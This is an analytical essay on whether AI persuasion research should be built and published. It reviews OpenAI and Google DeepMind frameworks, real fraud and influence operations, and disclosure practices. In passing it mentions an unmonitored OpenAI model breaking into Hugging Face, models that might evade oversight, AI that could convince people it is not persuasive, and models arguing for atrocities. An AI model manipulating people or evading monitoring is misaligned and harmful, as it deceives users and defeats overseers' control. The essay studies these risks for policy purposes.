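An AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through rules for users. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that its risk is less clear-cut than the risk of a model helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. The vague wording of Google DeepMind's threshold supports this argument. A laboratory can measure how far a model moves opinions, but nobody has established how large a shift would signal a catastrophe.

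However, the consequences of a belief can last after the belief fades. An election result stands even if voters later change their minds, and a fraud victim may never recover the money. Corrections also require somebody to notice the deception. Targets are poor at this, so journalists, companies or governments would need to find the campaign and tell people about it.

Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI's decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Authoritarian states are an especially serious problem for the idea of social defences, because if a government runs the campaign and controls the press, the institutions that should correct the falsehood will be spreading it.

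Mowshowitz makes the more radical argument that a sufficiently persuasive future model could convince people not to want a harm reversed. It could also convince users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't especially persuasive. He accepts that a company can leave a harm out of its strictest rules if society can deal with it once it starts. But he thinks OpenAI has considered only the mundane and reversible kinds of persuasion, and that society could not deal with a model at the critical level of the 2023 scale in this way.

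The logic is sound, but it depends on an ability that no experiment has come close to showing. A model would have to persuade nearly everyone who might object, including people who never talk to it and people who hear the opposite case from another model. In experiments on conspiracy theories, AI was about as good at debunking the theories as at promoting them, so a single persuader would not necessarily dominate. That finding is less reassuring if one company or government controls the models most people use.

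Mowshowitz is more convincing when he argues that companies should track a danger long before it becomes serious. Two other critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn objected to the timing. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as models came closer to posing them. Their case is stronger now that researchers have found models that out-persuade human experts. But covert persuasion has had weak results in everyday chatbot use, which supports OpenAI's view that current models don't threaten catastrophe.

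This evidence justifies releasing current models without treating them like potential biological weapons, but not without testing them first. Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro needed only a few hundred volunteers. Monitoring after release can catch people who misuse a model, but it is slow to detect a large increase in the model's persuasiveness.

### Do the rules reach the research itself?

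Most of these rules would barely affect a persuasive model that a company trained for research and never released. The table shows how each company's framework would treat a dangerously persuasive model.

| Framework | Could the company keep training it? | Could the company release it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes if the risk was high after safeguards, no if it was critical | Only if safeguards reduced the risk to medium or below |
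| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since 2025 | Yes, because persuasion has no threshold | Yes, because persuasion has no threshold |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Yes, because manipulation has no tier | Only if OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Yes, with adequate security for the weights | Only if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level |

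Of the four frameworks, only OpenAI's 2023 framework could have stopped a model's training because the model was too persuasive. This limit applied only at the critical level, so it would not have affected any persuader that researchers have described so far. Still, when OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it also removed this limit on its own research.

Once a model reaches a Google DeepMind threshold for misuse, the company must show that its safeguards are good enough, but "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". It must secure the model's weights in either case. The company relies on baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, to prevent misuse by its own staff, and it currently sees no need for more.

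This is a reasonable way to treat most research. A model trained to persuade can't influence an election while it argues with simulated jurors on a company's servers, and training it to refuse would defeat the purpose of studying it. The danger comes from theft of the weights, which security addresses, misuse by staff, which staff controls address, and a later decision to release the weights, which the release rules address. But these protections are limited by how well the company understands what it has built.

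Google DeepMind's framework could miss a specialised persuader. It applies to "frontier" models, whose general abilities are close to or above those of Google's other models. A small model trained only to persuade would probably not qualify, although small models have gained the most from persuasion training. A persuader trained from a leading Gemini model would count as another version of that model under the framework. The company checks new versions for large changes in ability, but those checks draw on features such as size and general benchmark scores, which persuasion training might barely change. The company may add brief tests for specific dangers, but it promises a full assessment only before a model's first external release.

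The framework also doesn't specify whether a controlled experiment on people counts as external deployment, which Google DeepMind defines as releasing a model to people or organisations outside Google. Even if it does, the company can skip the full assessment for small, private releases that it judges to be low-risk. In one such experiment, Akbulut and colleagues had volunteers talk with a Gemini model that was sometimes instructed to manipulate them. Ethics reviewers would normally examine such a study, but their main job is to protect the volunteers, not to judge who might later misuse the model or the records of what persuaded people.

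OpenAI assesses a system that it uses only internally for the risks it tracks if the system is an agent that can do substantially more than earlier systems. An internal attacker like GPT-Red might qualify because it is useful for hacking, but a model equally good at persuading people would not match any tracked category. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions development and storage in its definition of systemic risk, but its risk assessment process applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight.

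The break-in at Hugging Face shows that an unreleased model is not necessarily contained. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The system checks all text that a model processes, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% more computing power. The requirement would presumably cover a model trained to persuade if it were built from one of OpenAI's best models, but a small one would fall below the cut-off. A monitor designed to detect break-ins also might not flag a very persuasive conversation.

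These rules apply less to university researchers. Company frameworks apply only to the companies that write them, so they would not cover an academic group that trained a persuader from a downloaded open-weight model. The EU's AI Act exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The ban on harmful manipulation would still apply to someone who later used the persuader against people in the EU, but by then that person would already have it. Under American policy on dangerous biological research, by contrast, the government can deny federal funding to an experiment before it starts.

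## Could the research spread the ability to people who would misuse it?

It could, and organised fraud groups would probably gain the most. They hold long private conversations with their targets, so a more persuasive model could increase how much they steal. Political propagandists would gain less at present, because their main obstacle is finding an audience that trusts them. The harm from publishing a method depends heavily on how many groups would use it but could not have developed it themselves, and nobody has measured this.

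### Who would use a persuader?

Fraudsters already use chatbots to help persuade their victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service for young men in Indonesia. Its social media adverts targeted men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers and automated replies built up the romance. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the target to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". OpenAI thinks the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest that they took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

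This group already had fluent text, so an AI trained to persuade would help it only by getting more conversations to end in a payment. The group also had records of real victims, which most researchers lack. Its status reports listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and how much the group hoped to take. Such records could help train a persuasive AI, so a group like this may lack the method more than the data.

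Companionship gives a persuader even more time with its target. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Other companies' models did the work that did not involve conversation, which implies that Claude wrote at least some of the messages. A legal companion app could also profit from persuasion, for example by talking users out of cancelling their subscriptions. Jones and Bergen suggest that if people come to rely on AI companions and advertising pays for them, the companies could sell influence over the companions' opinions to the highest bidder.

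Companies now sell political persuasion too. Jones and Bergen cite a 2023 prediction that cheap AI text would attract "propaganda-as-a-service" companies, and Anthropic has since found some. It traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, which seemed to change its politics to suit whoever was paying. It linked another operation to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. The platform profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and managed about a thousand fake accounts on X.

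| Possible user | Main limit now | What a persuader could add | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud group | Many targets never pay | More payments from the same conversations | Buying adverts, keeping accounts open, collecting money |
| Companion app | Users lose interest and leave | Longer subscriptions, more purchases | Keeping users' trust if they notice the pressure |
| Influence-for-hire company | Few real readers | Better arguments for people who do respond | Getting anyone to respond |
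| State propaganda agency | Audiences distrust it | Private conversations in many languages | Hiding who is behind them |

### What real influence campaigns lacked

Most of the influence campaigns that AI companies have exposed failed because hardly anyone saw them. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic and OpenAI rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads, from one to six. Anthropic put both the French and the Malaysian operations in category two, meaning they used several platforms or sites but did not spread to real communities. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, OpenAI put a Chinese campaign against American data centres in category one, for campaigns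 that stay on a single platform.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two campaigns that spread much further. It rated a Russian campaign five and an Iranian one four, when few earlier campaigns had risen above two (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The Russian operators appear to have controlled a research centre that employed people in Latin America. These employees wrote much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for forged leaks and the scripts of fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, one recording purported to show a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz. It spread far enough for the government to deny it.

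The Iranian campaign allows a rough comparison between placing articles in news outlets and posting comments on social media. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. They had the same AI for both, but the articles appeared in publications that already had readers. Even so, Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

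OpenAI had seen the same pattern in February with posts that a Russian network generated in a single batch. Some received almost no views and others tens of thousands, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was a main reason for the difference. Anthropic found that campaigns reached more real people through state media, including radio and global television, than through any other channel.

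Some propagandists instead try to look credible by using other people's work and names. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed Israeli think tank with copied academic papers and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the think tank's website listed at least three of the council's experts who had never heard of it. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people.

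OpenAI found that the two October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier. This is good evidence that more persuasive AI would not have made the failed campaigns succeed. It is weaker evidence about what the successful ones achieved, because the Breakout Scale measures how far a campaign spreads rather than whether it changes beliefs. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign propaganda but treats its effect on public opinion as an open question.

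These reports also mostly miss propagandists who run open-weight models on their own computers. ChatGPT refused to help one user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI learned this only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the status reports.

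Most of these campaigns published material for anyone to read, so they had little use for a model good at one-to-one conversation. In one exception that Anthropic found, someone had cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. Those people already trusted the name on the account and were willing to reply, so a skilled persuader could have had a real effect on them.

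### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge whether publishing research enables more misuse than it prevents. Publication helps an attacker only if they can understand and apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the research but not to discover it themselves.

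Similarly, publication helps defenders only if they learn something new from it, somebody then works on a solution, a good solution exists, and it is practical to adopt. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a programmer can often fix one within weeks and automatic updates deliver the fix to millions of computers. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can hardly stop recognising each other by voice.

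One paper tentatively concludes that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it. The paper deliberately leaves out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so its conclusion is not by itself an argument for secrecy.

The groups that could use published persuasion research but couldn't do it themselves probably include the larger fraud groups and the influence-for-hire companies. A lone scammer would struggle to train a model and can already get decent messages from a chatbot. A government with its own AI engineers doesn't need a published method, and it may also hire a company that has such engineers, like the Chinese firm GoLaxy. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents which suggest that GoLaxy uses AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The operator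 of the fake dating apps falls between these extremes. It could build many apps and run their servers, but Anthropic's account gives no sign that it did its own research.

Which of these groups can use the research depends on what researchers release. Shevlane and Dafoe expect an original insight to help highly skilled people most, code to help those with less skill, and model weights to help those who cannot afford the training. A small persuader costs little to train, so releasing its weights would save an influence-for-hire company little money. The weights would be more useful to a fraud group that can run a model but has nobody who can train one.

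Coding agents have changed this since 2020. The company in Istanbul used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build the dashboards that ran its fake accounts. A similar company could ask an agent to turn a written method into working software, so withholding the code now protects less than it did. But agents also make it easier to reinvent a method that nobody has published. Less skilled groups can now apply research, which lowers the bottom edge of the Goldilocks zone, and more groups can do without it, which lowers the top edge. It is not obvious which edge is falling faster.

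Publication may not help the best-equipped defenders much either. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies employ many AI researchers and would often find the same insight first. Banks, election officials and charities that support fraud victims have no such staff. They need to know how persuasive AI has become and how to recognize its attempts to persuade, but they would probably have little use for instructions for training a persuasive model.

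### People cannot be retrained like a model

After GPT-Red found ways to take control of OpenAI's models, OpenAI could train the next model to resist those attacks and give it to every user at once. Nobody can protect the public from persuasion and deception in this way. The available defences are warnings, labels, corrections and practice, and the evidence for most of them is discouraging.

Labels and warnings had little effect in the experiment with sponsored books. People probably understood that the chatbot was advertising but still found its recommendations useful. The test involved a free book, so a clear warning might work better when someone could lose their savings.

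Corrections worked better in the conspiracy theory experiments, but a fraud victim usually gets one only after the money has gone.

Experience does not reliably protect people either. Another group that OpenAI banned, also very likely in Cambodia, posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims and then charged them fees in advance. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public alerts, but such warnings do not reach or convince everyone. The targets had already lost money to one fraud, so they had reason to be careful, though they are not typical because the scammers chose people who badly wanted their money back.

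Practice under safer conditions might do more. Psychologists use the term "inoculation" for showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise the real thing. People could practise against an AI persuader that explains its tactics afterwards. This would be one of the few ways building persuaders could directly protect the public, although an ordinary chatbot with suitable instructions would probably be good enough. The practice would also need to include honest arguments. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people who learn to expect false content may start to distrust true information too. Similarly, the language model trained only to resist persuasion became worse at answering questions.

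Automatic detection has its own problems. An attacker can train a model to evade a freely available detector, and could do the same with one that spots manipulative tactics. Even a good detector may be impractical. To catch cloned voices, for example, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag innocent ones.

Defences that don't depend on the victim's judgement look more promising. The fake dating service had to buy adverts, keep accounts on Telegram and receive bank transfers. An advertising platform could have rejected the adverts, and a bank can protect a customer by delaying an unusual payment, however persuasive the scammer was. Such measures are much closer to a software patch because a few companies can introduce them for millions of people. They also require little or no research on training AI to persuade. Politics has fewer such defences,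 since nobody should be able to delay a person's vote because that person recently changed their mind.

### Would advertisers and sellers build persuaders anyway?

Many researchers argue that publishing changes little because businesses already want persuaders, as Meta's advertising model and the sales chatbot Javo show. In *PersuaRL*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the consulting company Accenture, built a system to sell car insurance. Trained people first wrote 50 sales conversations by playing the agent and the customer. GPT-4o then drafted many more, and human reviewers filtered them to produce a collection of 1,931.

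Before each reply, the system chooses which of four specialised models to consult. These respectively identify the best persuasion strategy, what the customer wants, the customer's mood and the important insurance terms. Reinforcement learning trains the system to choose well. The reward scores each reply on its fit with the persuasion strategy, its fit with the customer's intent, its relevance to the conversation, whether it avoids repetition, and how persuasive and engaging a judging model finds it, with no separate score for accuracy.

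PersuaRL is stronger evidence that companies want persuasive AI than that such AI is dangerous. During training, the conversation follows a script regardless of what the system writes, so training never tests whether a reply would have changed the customer's next answer. Commercial demand can still lead to open publication. Kirti and colleagues made their code and dataset public, although a car insurer may have little reason to share what works on its own customers.

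Open-weight models strengthen the argument that misuse will happen anyway, because training can make a small one about as persuasive as a much larger model. Open-weight models are also improving for reasons unrelated to persuasion research. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's written reasoning, then trained newer versions of Qwen on it. Qwen is the model series used for the Old Bailey prosecutors. Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained this way.

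Jones and Bergen mention two more reasons why AI persuasion might add little. A model may be no more persuasive than the best messages people can write, and AI content for opposing sides may cancel out. The contest with expert debaters has weakened the first reason. The second may hold in an election with several well-funded campaigns, but it doesn't apply to fraud, where usually nobody sends the victim equally persuasive counterarguments.

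The main reply is that even if someone could build the ability, not everyone who wants it has it. Meta's advertising method is not much use to a fraud group that can't see the data or the code. A clear public method saves newcomers time and reaches people who would never have tried. Shevlane and Dafoe add that looking only at the most capable attackers is misleading. A well-funded state might gain nothing from a paper that helps many smaller groups.

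Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons this way, all of them publish, and each can truthfully say that its own paper made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is a sensible way to set a rule, but withholding a particular paper still prevents little harm if its method is already public and easy to follow.

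### A rough estimate of the uplift

A calculation with invented numbers can show which of these disagreements matters most. It concerns fraud, because money is easier to count than damage to an election, and it estimates the extra losses from publishing one method for training a persuader:

extra losses = N × a × B × g × t

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Fraud groups that hold long, AI-assisted conversations | 300 |
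| a | Share of them that train a persuader only because of the publication | 2% |
| B | What each group takes per year | $1 million |
| g | Increase in takings from the trained persuader | 10% |
| t | Time until they would have got the method elsewhere | 1 year |

With these values, six groups (2% of 300) each take an extra $100,000 over one year, so the publication causes $600,000 of extra losses. Only the value of B is even loosely based on a real case. It is about $2,700 a day, in line with the unverified claims of the group behind the fake dating service.

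The next table changes one assumption at a time. Losses to these groups total $300 million a year, and the last column gives the share of those losses that defenders would have to prevent for one year to cancel out the harm.

| Scenario | a | g | Extra losses | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2% | 10% | $600,000 | 0.2% |
| Gain like that of the commercial models | 2% | 6% | $360,000 | 0.12% |
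| Gain like that of the small Llama model | 2% | 51% | $3.06 million | 1.02% |
| Nearly every group could get the method anyway, or could not use it | 0.1% | 10% | $30,000 | 0.01% |
| The method comes as an easy tool | 30% | 10% | $9 million | 3% |

The two gains give some idea of what g might be, although they come from the experiments on political opinions, and a 6% larger shift in opinion need not mean 6% more money. There is no comparable evidence for a, the share of groups that would adopt the method because of the publication. It could be close to zero or quite large. Raising a from 0.1% to 30% multiplies the losses by 300, while replacing the smaller gain with the larger one multiplies them by less than nine. People who think publication is harmless and people who think it is reckless may therefore agree about how persuasive AI is and disagree mainly about a.

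In this example, publication does more harm than good if a × g is larger than the reduction in losses that the research makes possible, assuming that both last for one year. The comparison doesn't depend on the number of groups or how much they steal. With the starting values, a reduction of just 0.2% would be enough to offset the harm, but it has to come from publishing the method. Losses that banks prevent by delaying suspicious payments wouldn't count, because banks would prevent them with or without publication. A defence could also keep working for years after the attackers' head start had ended, which would favour publication.

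For a political campaign, the formula would need to include audience size. Anthropic matched one Claude-written Telegram post about Moldova to a published version with about 2,000 views. Suppose each view was a different person and the post changed the minds of 1% of them (another invented figure), or 20 people. A post that was 10% more persuasive would win over 22, while the original post would win over 40 if its audience doubled. As long as most campaigns have so few readers, their operators would usually do better to spend money on popular accounts or friendly editors than on training a persuasive model.

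Both calculations assume a modest gain in persuasiveness. If reinforcement learning produced a persuader that quadrupled a fraud group's takings, g would be 300%, and the starting estimate would rise from $600,000 to $18 million. Many more groups would then have a reason to adopt the method, which would also raise a. Experiments on people have not shown that training can produce a gain close to that large.

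## What do researchers publish, and what do they withhold?

Academic researchers who study persuasion usually publish their code and data, and tend to withhold at most the model they trained. Companies describe their methods and results but withhold their strongest systems. Outside rules have little influence on either group. For example, on the checklist of a leading machine-learning conference, authors have answered that the question about safeguards doesn't apply because they aren't releasing a risky model. Yet they published what someone would need to retrain it.

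### From full release to internal use

Releasing everything, including the trained weights, makes research as easy as possible to check but does nothing to prevent misuse. Releasing only a test can also make checking much easier. Begmuratov (2026), a participant in a five-week AI safety project, used the public Attempt to Persuade Eval to test four open-weight models on 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories. The models tried to persuade users in 85% to 100% of cases, in line with the original results. Begmuratov also noticed that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek. A newcomer could do this in weeks because Kowal and colleagues had released the test's code. The code measures whether a model will try to persuade and doesn't make it any better at persuading, so releasing it added little risk of misuse.

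Many researchers publish their method, data and code but not the trained model. Withholding the model stops people who could run it but couldn't train one themselves. How much protection this gives depends on the cost of training. Kane and colleagues built models with hidden faults, such as flattery, to test their method of finding them. Each model took about two hours to train on a single high-end processor, and the code, data and settings are public, so someone else could recreate a withheld model in an afternoon. By contrast, few other groups could afford the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-Red.

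Schwarzer and Niekum withheld the trained models and automatically written attack prompts from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They published the settings, which they describe as sufficient to regenerate both. Other researchers can therefore repeat the work, but they will get slightly different models and can't examine the originals.

Computer security researchers have long argued about when to publish a flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes two positions. Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes the flaw to force defenders to act. Under responsible disclosure, the researcher tells the affected company privately, agrees on a period for repairs, and publishes later. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers while they could still exploit it, and other researchers eventually get all the details.

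Kowal and colleagues warned Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by sending them an earlier version of their paper. The next version of Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for clearly harmful acts much less often. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 almost never did. The timing suggests that the warning helped, but the companies may already have been planning the changes.

At Google, the private warning produced a temporary improvement at best. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request to argue for acts such as torture and mass murder. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so 35% of the time, while the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed close to zero. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers had it reason for longer. Outsiders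 could discover the relapse because they still had the test.

A warning also helps only if somebody can fix the problem, and a researcher who finds a technique that persuades or deceives people has no developer to notify.

Researchers can also limit access to people they have vetted. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level scale of disclosure that separates the evidence for a claim from the dangerous ability. At one level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records only with vetted people who will try to replicate the result. At a more restricted level, they publicly register that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen or defences exist. Registration lets outsiders know that the withheld material exists, so they can ask for it.

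*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) includes a plan for offering different levels of access to its "convince-wrong" templates, which are prompts for persuading models of wrong answers. The plan provides for an outside review of the content and a different licence for each level.

Vetting keeps out casual misusers, but it takes work, and it may exclude researchers without a well-known employer. Someone like Begmuratov might not have been approved. In a milder case, some of Schwarzer and Niekum's tests used toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and anyone who wants to repeat those tests now needs approval from the collection's hosts. Vetting also stops working if one approved person leaks the files.

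Keeping a system internal gives the strongest protection, provided nobody steals it and no employee misuses it. OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its deployed models so that attackers can't get the skills it trained into GPT-Red. It still published the general method and the results, and it named a new type of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. That attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6.

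Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's figures because they can't confirm that GPT-Red does better than human red-teamers. Other developers also can't use GPT-Red to protect their own models.

### What recent projects chose

*Fool's Gold* (2026), from one of the more cautious projects, describes open-weight models trained to deceive attackers by giving faulty instructions for dangerous procedures if someone has removed their safety training. The table compares the project's release choices with those of other projects.

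| Researchers | What they made public | What they kept back, restricted or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on GPT-Red | General method, results, sample conversations | The model |
| King, on Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments | All materials needed to run the same kind of experiment on people | The weights of Gemini |
| Wei and colleagues, on the Old Bailey games | Code, prompts, training configurations | No restrictions on the code |
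| Kowal and colleagues, on attempts to persuade | Code and prompts | Warned three developers before publishing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on political persuasion in *Science* | Data and code for repeating the analysis | The GPT-4o reward model, which OpenAI hosts |
| Kane and colleagues, on hidden behaviours | Code, data, settings | Any model with a high risk of misuse |
| Schwarzer and Niekum, on rare failures | Code and settings | Trained models and attack prompts |
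| *Fool's Gold* | Method and results | Models without their safety training, sensitive instructions |

Researchers most often withhold the model, but records of what changed real people's minds would probably be more useful to a manipulator. If researchers restrict access to only one part of a persuasion project, it should probably be the full text of the conversations, because others can check the statistics using only the numerical results.

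Google DeepMind's experimental materials could also help a company learn which kinds of manipulation work best on its customers. This risk seems small because advertisers already know how to run controlled experiments. Publishing the materials lets other researchers test Google DeepMind's conclusions.

The conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective at manipulation than Gemini 2.5 Pro needs testing. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of a change in belief roughly doubled in Google's results, but the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. They think the newer model is probably more effective. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the error bars are also compatible with no increase. Researchers could check by using the public materials to run a larger experiment.

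### What conferences ask of authors

Researchers who publish at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, complete a checklist of 16 questions that appears with the paper. Question 11 is about safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. Under the guidelines, "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risks. NeurIPS recommends releasing risky models with safeguards such as usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters, but it acknowledges that this is difficult and asks authors only to make a "best faith effort".

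Kane and colleagues answered "not applicable" because they would never release their high-risk models and considered their datasets too narrow to be dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum gave the same answer because they were not releasing any trained models. The answer is reasonable for these projects, which involved models that flatter users or guard a password. But someone who had trained a highly persuasive model could withhold it and give the same answer while publishing the code, data and settings needed to train another.

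Other parts of the checklist encourage authors to release more. Authors must state whether they have disclosed enough for others to reproduce their main results, and whether their data and code are open. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to its contribution. A separate question covers effects on society, and its guidelines tell authors to point out any "direct path" to harmful uses. No question is directly about whether the authors should have built the model.

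Persuasion researchers' ethics statements are often no more demanding. Wei and colleagues explain that they never instructed their models to misbehave and that their findings can help people design safer systems. Their statement doesn't discuss what someone else could do with the training code. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, acknowledge that developers could use their findings to make models more persuasive to particular groups for harmful purposes. They sincerely "advise against such efforts", though this won't stop a fraudster, and call for ways to detect and prevent manipulation. They also make their code and data public.

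Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, studied how persuasion unfolds during a conversation. They call the risks minimal because they created no persuasive model or dataset, but they acknowledge that their findings could help someone target particular psychological profiles. Their judgement is probably right, since their clearest finding was a moderate link between extraversion and emotional appeals, and they warn that extraversion is hard to predict from text. Their case would have been more convincing if they had used this evidence to estimate the risk.

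Some researchers limit the topics they study. *MA²P* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for persuasion, avoids political persuasion and sensitive personal traits, and tests the system only on simulated people. The team promises to release the code, prompts and knowledge base with notes on appropriate uses. But the limits apply only to the team's own experiments, and someone who downloads the code can use it on other topics.

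Other projects leave the safeguards for later. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* lists misinformation and the online grooming of children among the possible misuses of persuasive agents, but leaves it to future work to build ethical constraints into its training method. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) recommends a cheap way to make a small model more persuasive, which could help with education or awareness campaigns but would help propagandists just as much. It names transparency, detection and regulation as priorities for future research.

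*Fool's Gold* has a more useful statement because it measures a danger and explains what was done about it. The researchers intended the faulty instructions to fail, but a procedure that fails can still be dangerous. A check of 1,408 examples found that about 9% might make the procedure more hazardous. The researchers withheld the sensitive text, stored the generated text under access controls, and rejected the idea that a research purpose justifies unrestricted release. The NeurIPS checklist doesn't require anything comparable.

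### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known gradual release of a language model was OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. In February, OpenAI announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November. Meanwhile, it worked with outside research groups to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect its output.

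OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers nine months to gather evidence. Cornell University researchers found that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the full model probably added little danger. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideologies. By November 2019, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

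Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and making its claims hard for academics to check. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the critics were right, because delaying GPT-2's release may have helped prevent it, or the model may have written too poorly to be of much use to propagandists.

In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, two recent graduates released their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A small model trained to persuade would probably cost far less to copy.

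### How far the comparison with biology goes

Biologists have faced the same choice with much more dangerous material. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The American advisory board on dual-use biology asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Officials considered giving those details only to approved scientists but found no practical way. The board changed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full later that year.

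By the time the board gave its advice, the altered viruses already existed and scientists were discussing the results, so reviewers could affect only what the papers contained. American policy now puts more weight on funding decisions, which officials make before an experiment begins.

Security researchers have faced government controls too. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* notes that intrusion software is a controlled export under both EU rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. It also reports that the idea of "dual-use research of concern" has spread from biology to AI. But biology's rules are hard to apply to persuasion.

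A government can inspect the samples, trained staff and secure laboratory that a biologist needs to work on a dangerous virus, but someone can train a small persuasive model on a rented processor. Biologists can list the pathogens and types of experiment that worry them most, whereas there is no agreement on how persuasive a model must be to count as dangerous. Governments pay for much of biology research and can attach conditions to the money, but companies pay to train most of the leading AI models.

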